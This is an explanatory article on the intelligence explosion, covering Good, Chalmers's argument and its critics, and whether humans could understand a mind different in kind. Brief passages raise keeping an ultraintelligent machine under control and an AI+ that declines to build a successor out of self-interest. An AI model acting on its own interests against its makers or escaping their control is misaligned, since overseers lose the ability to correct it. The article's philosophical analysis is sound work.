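# The intelligence explosion and whether humans could understand the minds it would produce

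## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is a mind different in kind?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level, in which each generation of intelligent machines creates a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For decades it was discussed mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, until the philosopher David Chalmers set it out as premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), so that critics could see which step to deny. The paper drew a series of replies. In one of them, *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan accepted the basic premise and asked how well humans could understand a mind whose basic organisation is better than their own, not merely faster.

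The intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast and how far intelligence would rise. Shanahan's separate question is what sort of mind would result and whether people could understand it.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term. Chalmers traces stories of this sort back to John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932). Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), includes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said it was probable that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". According to the same timeline, Good described the mechanism in 1959, six years before he called it an intelligence explosion.

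The classic statement is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument takes him only a few lines, and with the missing steps put in it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
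4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It can therefore design something better than the best that humans can design, and so something better than itself.
5. The successor is a better designer than its maker, so by the same reasoning it too can design something better than itself, and so on.

Chalmers supplies the fourth step, which Good left to the reader. He also states a condition that Good passed over, that each machine must actually do what it is capable of doing. Good moved from what such a machine "could" do to what would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine might have the ability and never use it. Chalmers's version also has a premise about the size of the gains, because an endless series of gains can add up to very little if each is much smaller than the last.

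Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the sentence, but the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted Good in 1993. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

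Chalmers replaced "ultraintelligent" with three terms for increasing levels of intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The intelligence explosion itself is the progression from AI+ to AI++. For the sake of argument, Chalmers assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value. He stipulates that it concerns only behaviour, so a machine with superintelligent outputs counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. He also treats speed separately, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts in half the time does not count as more intelligent.

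For Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), the explosion ends in systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole, not just those of a single genius. Newer definitions tend to use the pace of research instead of levels of intelligence. GovAI's 2026 policy analysis, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, defines an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* classifies explosions by what AI must improve to keep the acceleration going: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. These definitions keep Good's loop but replace "intelligence" with "progress", which is easier to measure but tells us less about the resulting minds.

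### Other meanings of "singularity"

Many people know the intelligence explosion as "the singularity", a word that has done the subject some harm because it covers several different claims. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted those claims into three schools.

He links the accelerating change view with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds that change speeds up because each technology helps produce the next. In the strong version, change follows curves smooth enough to predict when artificial intelligence will arrive. This could be true even if no machine ever designed its own successor.

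Yudkowsky calls the second school, which treats the singularity as a limit on prediction, the event horizon and attributes it to Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point past which "our models must be discarded" and reported that writers of hard science fiction had already begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. The strong form of the claim, as Yudkowsky states it, is that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent, just as nobody can predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing at its level.

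The third school is Good's explosion. Yudkowsky compares its strong form to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. He points out that the modest versions of the three views support one another, but the strong versions contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computing to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, is predicting something the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming a steady pace of progress, which the explosion would disrupt.

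Chalmers adds a stricter, mathematical meaning, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. It builds on a 1985 argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which was about speed alone. If AI systems design the processors they run on, each faster processor speeds up the design of the next. Chalmers combines this with growth in intelligence. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this can go on forever. The first round takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. After *n* rounds, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, which is always less than four, so infinitely many rounds fit inside four years. Speed has by then grown by a factor of 2ⁿ and intelligence by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. Ten rounds give a machine about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent, though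 it is unclear whether such a figure for intelligence means anything.

Physics rules out infinite intelligence, as Chalmers says, but it may allow intelligence far above the human level. He uses "singularity" for Good's mechanism, with or without a speed-up or infinite intelligence. The term "intelligence explosion" avoids this confusion.

### Minds that differ in kind

A mind's "cognitive architecture" is its basic organisation, including what kinds of memory it has, how it represents things and how it controls its own activity, as distinct from what it knows. Working memory, for example, holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. An adult can keep roughly four or five separate items in it, and learning more facts does not raise that number. People get round the limit by writing things down or by grouping several items into one familiar unit, such as a telephone number they know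 well. But when a problem has twenty quantities that all depend on one another, most people have to work through it piece by piece. A mind that could hold all twenty at once might simply see the answer.

The usual classification of ways a mind can be better than a human one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on the book, summarizes the three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be quicker or better at the things they can do. The post compares these forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster,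 baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

Quality is the hard one to define, because nobody has met an example above the human range. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals, and people who lack some particular mental capacity with people who have it. Vinge had drawn a similar distinction two decades earlier. He called a speeded-up human mind "weakly" superhuman and thought that most speculation went no further. To show what speed alone leaves out, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to a single human insight. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

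Bostrom holds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the others, so what they could eventually bring about is much the same, even though their direct abilities may differ a great deal. The distinction is therefore less important for predicting what superintelligence could do to the world, but it matters a lot for whether people could understand it, because speeding up a human mind does not make it a different kind of mind.

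Shanahan sets a stricter test in a footnote. He borrows the label AI+ from Chalmers but wants to rely less on a notional scale of intelligence, so he rules out any mind that engineers could reach just by making a human-level machine "faster, larger (in any relevant sense), or more numerous". A mind that passes this test is different in kind. Ruling out faster and more numerous minds excludes Bostrom's speed and collective forms, and ruling out larger ones excludes some of what Bostrom would count as quality. The mind with twenty places in working memory has a different architecture from ours in one respect and might solve problems that defeat every human being, but it fails the test because it is a human-like mind with a larger part. To pass, a mind would need something that enlargement can't supply, perhaps a new form of representation as different from ours as language is from a dog's barking.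 Shanahan's own candidate is a mind without the human habit of dividing the world into subject and object.

The test's strictness depends on how broadly one reads the bracketed words "any relevant sense" in his definition. If they cover every quantity that could be increased, much of what looks new may turn out to be only a difference in size. Even human intelligence might not count as different in kind from that of apes, if a human brain turned out to be an ape's brain with more of everything. A critic could fairly call the test too severe, since it might exclude the most impressive jump in intelligence known so far. The test is still useful because it isolates the case in which human experience would be the poorest guide.

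Shanahan places his candidate in the space of possible minds, the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 term for the range of all minds that could exist, natural or artificial. According to *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), Sloman thought this space had many breaks in it, and was neither a smooth continuum nor a simple split between things with minds and things without. If Sloman was right, differences in kind are normal in this space, and human minds occupy a small part of it.

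An intelligence explosion and a mind different in kind could each occur without the other. Suppose that every generation of machines kept the same design and only gained memory and processors, and that intelligence on Chalmers's scale rose steeply as a result. That would be an explosion ending in AI++, but none of the machines would pass Shanahan's test. Chalmers uses the comparison with a mouse to set a distance in intelligence and says nothing there about architecture, though the comparison may suggest a difference in kind. Now suppose that engineers built, by hand, one machine whose way of thinking no enlarged human mind could reproduce, and that it was hopeless at designing machines. That would be a difference in kind without an explosion. Good kept the two claims apart. He was certain of the explosion, but wrote of the machines that ultraintelligent machines would go on to design, "who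 am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image.

### Five senses of understanding a mind

Whether humans could understand such a mind depends on what "understand" means, and writers on the subject shift between at least five meanings. The example of a dog and its owner shows that it is possible to understand another mind in one of these senses but not in another.

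One way to understand a mind is to be able to predict what it will do. A dog's owner, for example, knows that the dog will run to the door when the bell rings. Yampolskiy defines understanding this way, saying that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. Vinge's limit on prediction and the example of Deep Blue both concern this kind of understanding.

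Another way to understand a mind is to interpret it as having beliefs and aims. The owner sees the dog scratching under the sofa and concludes that it wants the ball and thinks the ball is there. Such interpretation often helps prediction, but it also requires the behaviour to make sense as somebody's behaviour. Shanahan opens his paper with a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein about understanding in this sense: "If a lion could talk we would not understand him". On Shanahan's reading, understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes biology and values as well as culture, and the lion does not share ours. An artificial mind might have even less in common with us.

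Understanding a mind's ideas is harder than predicting its actions or knowing what it wants. A dog can often predict its owner and has some notion of what the owner wants, but it will never follow the owner's thoughts about a mortgage, because it lacks the concepts and cannot acquire them. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, and Colin McGinn has argued that it prevents humans from understanding how the brain gives rise to consciousness. If some ideas are closed to humans, a superior mind might still have them, and people could then watch it act successfully on thoughts that nobody could explain to them.

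Explaining how a mind works is a scientific task that requires no sympathy with it. A neuroscientist may know a good deal about the circuits behind a dog's sense of smell without ever interacting with the dog. Good hoped that his theory of how groups of neurons work together would partly explain the first ultraintelligent machine, and his doubts about later machines were about whether they could be explained in this way. Yampolskiy offers something close to a proof that such explanation must sometimes fail. He argues that a human mind has only finitely many possible states and some possible minds have vastly more, so no human could fully understand those minds. But this argument rules out only full understanding, and engineers can explain how a modern processor works even though none of them can hold all its states in mind.

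The last sense is knowing what it is like to be the mind in question. The owner may predict what the dog will do, tell what it wants and study its brain, and still have no idea what a walk is like for an animal that relies so much on smell. With a machine, the first question is whether it has any experience at all. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system could meet his definition of AI++ and have none. In that case nobody could know what it is like to be that system, but only because there would be nothing to know, not because human understanding had failed.

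## How does Chalmers argue from human-level AI to superintelligence?

Chalmers gets to superintelligence in three steps, and he names each premise after the job it does:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on a precise forecast. Chalmers's own view in 2010 was that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He still did not expect it within twenty years when he debated the philosopher Daniel Dennett in public, in an event that Brockman published in 2019 as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*

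All the premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build intelligent machines. The definition leaves out some things that could prevent an explosion, because if it covered everything, the conclusion would only be that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, the amplification premise is false, and their inability does not count as a defeater.

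Resource limits are a harder case, as Chalmers admits in a footnote. Suppose a machine has worked out how to build a better one but cannot get enough electricity to run it. One could say that the machine has the capacity but circumstances prevent it from using that capacity, or that it never had the capacity. Chalmers thinks the choice matters little for his purposes, but a real shortage of chips or power would leave his argument intact on the first description and count against a premise on the second.

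### Human-level AI

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. A brain is a machine in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws. Chalmers argues that people will eventually be able to emulate that machine, since they keep getting better at simulating biological systems and there seems to be no limit to this progress. The emulation would behave about as intelligently as the original, which is enough to make it AI because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

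Several well-known objections to AI have much less force against this argument. John Searle and Ned Block hold that a system could duplicate a person's behaviour and still have no mind, but a mindless system would still count as AI if intelligence is measured by behaviour. J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argue, in different ways, that the human mind can do things that no computer program can. Chalmers points out that an AI need not be a computer program. Penrose, for instance, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but those processes are physical, so engineers might build a device that uses them too. The argument is still open to the objection that something non-physical steers the brain in a way nobody could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness. He finds little evidence for this stronger claim but does not consider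 the question settled.

Other critics said that intelligence needs a body and a culture, or that the brain is too complex to emulate. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robot body and intelligent companions, or could simulate the surroundings along with the brain. As an admittedly rough guess, he allowed a century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third for the body and its environment.

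Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how hard it is to evolve would be living on such a planet, so the fact that it evolved here is little evidence about the odds. In their reply to Chalmers, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom offered the partial answer that some intelligence evolved separately in animals such as octopuses. That is evidence about the earlier stages, but no octopus has reached the human level. Chalmers later decided to rely mainly on emulation and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

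### From AI to AI+

This choice makes the next step harder, because brain emulation does not lead beyond the human level by itself. The extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. If AI comes from an extendible method, then by definition people will soon be able to extend the method, and the result will be AI+. But the claim that AI will come from such a method needs support.

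Not every method of producing human-level intelligence can be improved to produce greater intelligence. The standard method is to have a child, and Chalmers remarks that better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Improving a brain emulation makes it more faithful to the original brain, and a perfectly faithful copy is only as intelligent as the original. Running the copy faster would not make it AI+, because Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence. Emulation could still help indirectly. Large groups of emulated researchers on fast hardware might find a better method sooner than humans would, and scientists could alter an emulated brain to see whether any change made it more intelligent.

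Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look much more extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from machine learning, so if human-level AI is built the same way, it will come from a method Chalmers considers extendible.

The method also needs to extend only far enough to take machines from the level of an average human to somewhere past the most intelligent one. Chalmers acknowledges the objections that humans may already be at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that their ability to create intelligence may happen to run out at the human level. He finds neither very plausible, because it would be surprising if evolution had just reached an upper limit.

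Chalmers also considers improving human brains directly, with drugs, genetics, surgery or implants. An enhanced person might discover further enhancements and start an intelligence explosion without anyone first building a human-level machine. He expects this to be a first stage at best, since biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit how far enhancement can go.

### From AI+ to AI++

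The amplification premise is Good's argument with the size of each gain written in. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, which may be human, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If one system is more intelligent than another by at least δ, then it can create a system more intelligent by at least δ than any the other can create.
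2. AI₀ was able to create AI₁, and AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ.
3. So AI₁ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than AI₁ itself. Absent defeaters it will, and the result is AI₂.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, AI₃ and every later system.
5. Enough steps of at least δ add up to AI++.

The first line is a form of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit, and Chalmers replied that the minimum step δ rules out such a series. But δ rules it out only if the thesis is true, and Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers growth assumptions of this kind undersupported.

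Chalmers notes that the argument works even if the thesis holds for only one kind of machine, as long as people can build that kind and it can build more of its own kind. The thesis also only has to hold until the machines reach superintelligence. If that takes a hundred steps, the thesis could fail at the thousandth without affecting the argument.

A machine far less intelligent than a person could also start an intelligence explosion if it were good enough at improving itself. Chalmers mentions the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines as a theoretical example. Schmidhuber thought they were well on the way to an explosion, but in 2012 Chalmers was wary of this claim because working versions lagged far behind the theory.

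### An explosion without "intelligence"

Many psychologists doubt that "intelligence" names a single thing, and even if it does in humans, the different abilities that go together in people may come apart in machines. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that does not use the word. It needs three quantities:

- G measures some specific capacity, such as the ability to program.
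- G′ (read "G prime") is the highest value of G that a system can give to something it creates.
- H measures a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science.

G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if humans can create a system with more G than they have, and if any increase in G along the resulting line of systems brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. Suppose G is programming ability, humans score 100, and they can create a machine that scores 110. That machine has 10% more G than humans, so its G′ is at least 10% higher too, and it can create a machine scoring at least 121. The next can create one scoring at least 133, and so on.

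After *n* generations, G has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ. A hundredfold rise therefore takes at most 49 generations, because the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of 1.1 is about 48.3. If the gain were 5% a generation, it would take 95.

The link between G and H can be much looser. Chalmers requires only that any level of H will appear once G is high enough. If scientific ability rises a hundredfold only when programming ability has risen a thousandfold, that rise takes 73 generations instead of 49. H may even be something the designers themselves lack. Better programmers would not obviously be happier, but they might be better at creating happy systems. If they chose to do so, happiness could grow in the machines they make.

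This version is easier to test, because people can compare programming ability without agreeing about intelligence in general, but it still has the problem of measurement. If the scores of the 49 machines are replaced with their base-10 logarithms, humans score 2 and the last machine scores about 4.03. The machines and their order haven't changed, but a hundredfold rise has become a doubling, and the percentage gain now shrinks with each generation. Chalmers recognizes that for almost any scale on which his original argument succeeds, there is another on which it fails. He answers that the only scales that matter are those that fit our intuitive judgements well enough for a high score to mean what people would call superintelligence. But those judgements come from comparing people with one another and with animals, so they give little guidance about how far apart two machines are when both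 are well beyond any human.

### The speed explosion

Solomonoff described a runaway growth in processor speed that requires no gain in intelligence. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. If successive design cycles take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, the total time approaches four years.

That limit depends on each doubling of speed taking the same amount of work. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the one before, each cycle would be a quarter shorter than the last, and the total would be eight years. If each took twice as much work, every cycle would last two years, so speed would keep doubling every two years. If every cycle also included six months in a factory that faster thinking could not shorten, ten doublings would take about nine years even with the work per doubling constant, and the total would grow without limit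 as the doublings continued.

Chalmers expects AI+ systems to run on hardware much faster than the brain, which supports the words "soon after" in the amplification premise. The premise needs some support of this kind, because fitting 49 generations into thirty years requires each machine to produce its successor in about seven months.

If gains in intelligence run out, greater speed could still make systems far more capable. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be as far above us as we are above a dog, if not a mouse. A system otherwise equal to the whole project would have to run about 158 million times as fast to do this, which would take 28 doublings of speed. By his rule, the added speed would not count as an increase in intelligence, but it could affect the world in much the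 same way.

### What could stop it

Chalmers groups the obstacles by the part of the argument they would block. Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might already be close to the upper limit of intelligence, or they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, so that the process never starts. Returns might also diminish. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the gains would compound to only about 21% in total.

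Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious of the structural obstacles. He points out that fairly small differences in ability between people can lead to very large differences in what they design, as when Alan Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This single example is weak evidence, particularly since Turing built on other people's work. Designers might also reach a point where every small change makes a machine worse. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many ways that some series of small improvements probably exists, and that designers can also go directly to a very different design if it looks promising.

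Correlation obstacles would let some capacity explode without improving others. For example, machines might become superb programmers but remain poor at science or at making peace. Chalmers considers the extent to which capacities are correlated an open question, but he suspects that enough of them are correlated to make the explosion interesting.

Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Some are situational, such as a war or a lack of energy. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Others are motivational, and he thinks these are the most likely obstacles. People may decide not to build AI+, or governments may forbid it. An AI+ may also decline to create a successor, perhaps because its designers made it reluctant or because it is intelligent enough to see that a successor would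 not be in its interests.

Chalmers thinks a single AI+ that badly wanted to create a more intelligent one could be enough to overcome this obstacle, if it were the first AI+. If it came later, other AI+ systems might keep it under control. He also reports asking cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to stop such research. They agreed that it would not, because stopping it would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

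Dennett's case in the 2019 debate was also largely about motives. According to Brockman's transcript, he granted that conscious AI is possible in principle but compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which engineers could build but nobody will because it would be foolish and too expensive. He wanted people to make intelligent tools and leave the decisions to humans. Chalmers replied that armies and financial firms will have strong reasons to take the slow human out of the loop. His example was car navigation, which began by suggesting routes and now steers some cars along them. The example shows how a tool can gain autonomy when that is convenient, but not that anyone would want a machine with goals of its own, which was Dennett's worry.

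### The symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium on Chalmers's article. In *Introduction*, the guest editor, Awret (2012), recalls that he and Chalmers settled on the idea for the symposium at a party after a conference on consciousness. They received enough commentaries to fill two issues.

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 contributions wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that an explosion is likely, and another eleven or so, including Shanahan's, were sympathetic. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Chalmers does not list the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness, in any of these groups. The eight AI researchers were divided, with three wholehearted supporters, three sympathisers and two wholehearted sceptics. None of the nine philosophers was a wholehearted supporter. These counts do not measure opinion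 in either field, because many of the writers were invited and Chalmers classified them himself.

Chalmers had hoped that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with the premises in detail, including the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who argued from the theory of computation. All three of the mild sceptics engaged with them at least a little.

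One of these was Dennett, whose *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) is mostly about consciousness. Chalmers finds only one concrete objection to the explosion in it. Dennett says that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replies that an explosion on a human-centred measure would still matter a great deal, because the measure captures something humans care about, and that the argument may also work for a less human-centred measure. This is a good answer to whether an explosion would be important, but it is less helpful for working out what the resulting minds would be like, because a high score on a human scale would give no information about abilities that humans had not thought to measure.

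The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion is too weak to be worth arguing for. According to Awret, Hanson accepts all three premises but expects ordinary historical and economic growth to produce the same result. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture makes whole societies more capable. Chalmers answers that this is much too slow. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but not AI++. Cultural growth is more powerful, but by Hanson's account it took about 100,000 years to raise human capacities by as much as the gap between a mouse and a human. Chalmers sees no argument for expecting another gain that large within a few centuries.

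Hanson had a reason to expect faster growth, since the trends he extrapolates are exponential. Hanson and Chalmers were also measuring different things, because Hanson cares about what a civilization can do collectively. A civilization could become enormously capable without containing any superintelligent individual, in which case there would be no superior mind for anyone to understand.

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz, the third mild sceptic, argues that Chalmers's reasoning "proves both too much and too little". Building on an argument of Bostrom's, he reasons that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist at some time, they will probably run simulations containing far more minds than the unsimulated world does, so we are probably in a simulation ourselves and the explosion has already happened. He adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we produced an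 AI++ that could threaten them.

Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but doubts that the simulators would destroy a simulated world. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulated universes at once, as scientists leave a program running overnight, and to look only at the statistics afterwards. Nobody would be watching most of these worlds, and their inhabitants would pose little danger to anyone outside, so there would be no need to destroy them. Both philosophers are guessing what superintelligent beings would want, which is the kind of prediction that Vinge thought impossible. Prinz also suggests that we may destroy ourselves first in more ordinary ways, through disease, weapons or damage to the environment. Chalmers allows that we might, but he counts such disasters as defeaters and claims only that there will be superintelligence if there are no defeaters.

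Chalmers was a little disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. One of the most interesting responses he met came instead from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley, who pointed out that Good's reasoning might apply to teaching. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better at teaching than anyone alive. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion".

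Nobody expects teaching to produce superteachers in this way. It is far from clear that any simple extension of ordinary training would produce one, so the method may not be extendible. It is also far from clear that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching, and Chalmers adds that the brain's capacity may cause diminishing returns anyway. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that a designer can replace the whole machine, while a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain.

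## Does more intelligence bring proportionally more power to create intelligence?

The teaching example distinguishes being good at something from being able to make others good at it. Chalmers's argument requires these abilities to rise together, and the proportionality thesis is the claim that they do so in the design of intelligence. If the thesis is false, the outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink.

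In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the size of the one before, so intelligence levels off about 21% above the start. With the same first gain, intelligence levels off at about 2.7 times the starting level if each gain is 90% as large as the last, and at about 130 times if each is 98% as large. The latter is more than the hundredfold increase that Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence. McDermott was right that shrinking gains can approach a limit, but the limit prevents an explosion only if it is low.

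According to Chalmers, McDermott also objected that no method of improving machines can be extended forever. Chalmers agrees that a single method probably won't lead all the way from AI to AI++, but he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new ones. When every small change makes a design worse, these systems can try "hill-leaping", his term for going straight to a distant design that looks better. Aircraft engineers did something like this when they turned to jet engines instead of refining the propeller. But someone has to find the better design first, and Chalmers gives no reason to think that each new design will be as easy to find as the last.

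Chalmers's positive evidence is the comparison between Turing and the average person. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large gains will continue through a long series of machines. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the machine Turing designed would need some design ability of its own, and it is not obvious that it had any.

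Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini raise a more basic doubt in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. A proportional increase makes sense only for quantities that we can multiply, and intelligence may not be one of them. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, with gypsum at 2 and diamond at 10, but it doesn't follow that diamond is five times as hard. If levels of intelligence have only an order of this kind, the thesis cannot be stated, because we can say that one machine is more intelligent than another but not that it is 10% more intelligent.

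### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to expect growth in intelligence to slow, and he argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not done enough to answer them. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

An intelligence explosion would require an unusual kind of growth, and Thorstad thinks that claims of such growth need unusually strong evidence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with world population, which once grew so fast that a famous model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect population to level off at around 11 billion.

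The comparison is a good warning against extending curves, but Chalmers's argument needs a much weaker assumption than Bostrom's model. Bales and colleagues sympathize with Thorstad's call for more evidence, but they repeat Chalmers's point that the thesis has to hold only as far as AI++, and add that it may work slowly and indirectly. A more intelligent machine might give human engineers an idea for a different system, which they then get working through years of trial and error. A hundredfold rise over thirty years requires sustained growth of about 17% a year, which is very fast but does not require a curve that goes to infinity.

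Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess and Go ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

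Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. GovAI cites measurements by the evaluation group METR in which this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. This answers the claim that no such measure exists, but developers were also using far more computing power each year, so we can't infer from this trend how much a gain in intelligence would achieve by itself.

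Physical limits are less controversial. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, they are hard to keep cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. GovAI accepts that computational and physical limits must eventually stop progress from accelerating, but says nobody knows how far away those limits are. Hardware limits matter less for an explosion driven by software, because better software gets more out of existing chips. Thorstad suspects that software may be approaching its limits too, since people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades. Recent price drops are evidence against this. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, and GovAI attributes a substantial part of the fall to better software.

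Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks starts from the fact that a process becomes only ten times faster if nine-tenths of it becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks, including human labour, training data and the computing power needed for experiments. Time is another, since training a leading model can take three months or more. If a hundredfold rise took 49 generations of 10% each, and each generation needed a separate three-month training run, training alone would take over twelve years. That would fit Chalmers's timescale of decades but not an explosion within a year or two.

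Developers may be able to get around some of these bottlenecks. They can improve one model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028, but in mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. In biology, answers often have to come from slower and more expensive real-world work. GovAI also cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent an explosion if software and hardware research are both automated fast enough. This shows that an explosion is possible in principle despite bottlenecks, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so the model can't show that bottlenecks won't prevent one in practice.

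### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad's remaining reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs; by the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher, so it will remain when machines do the research.

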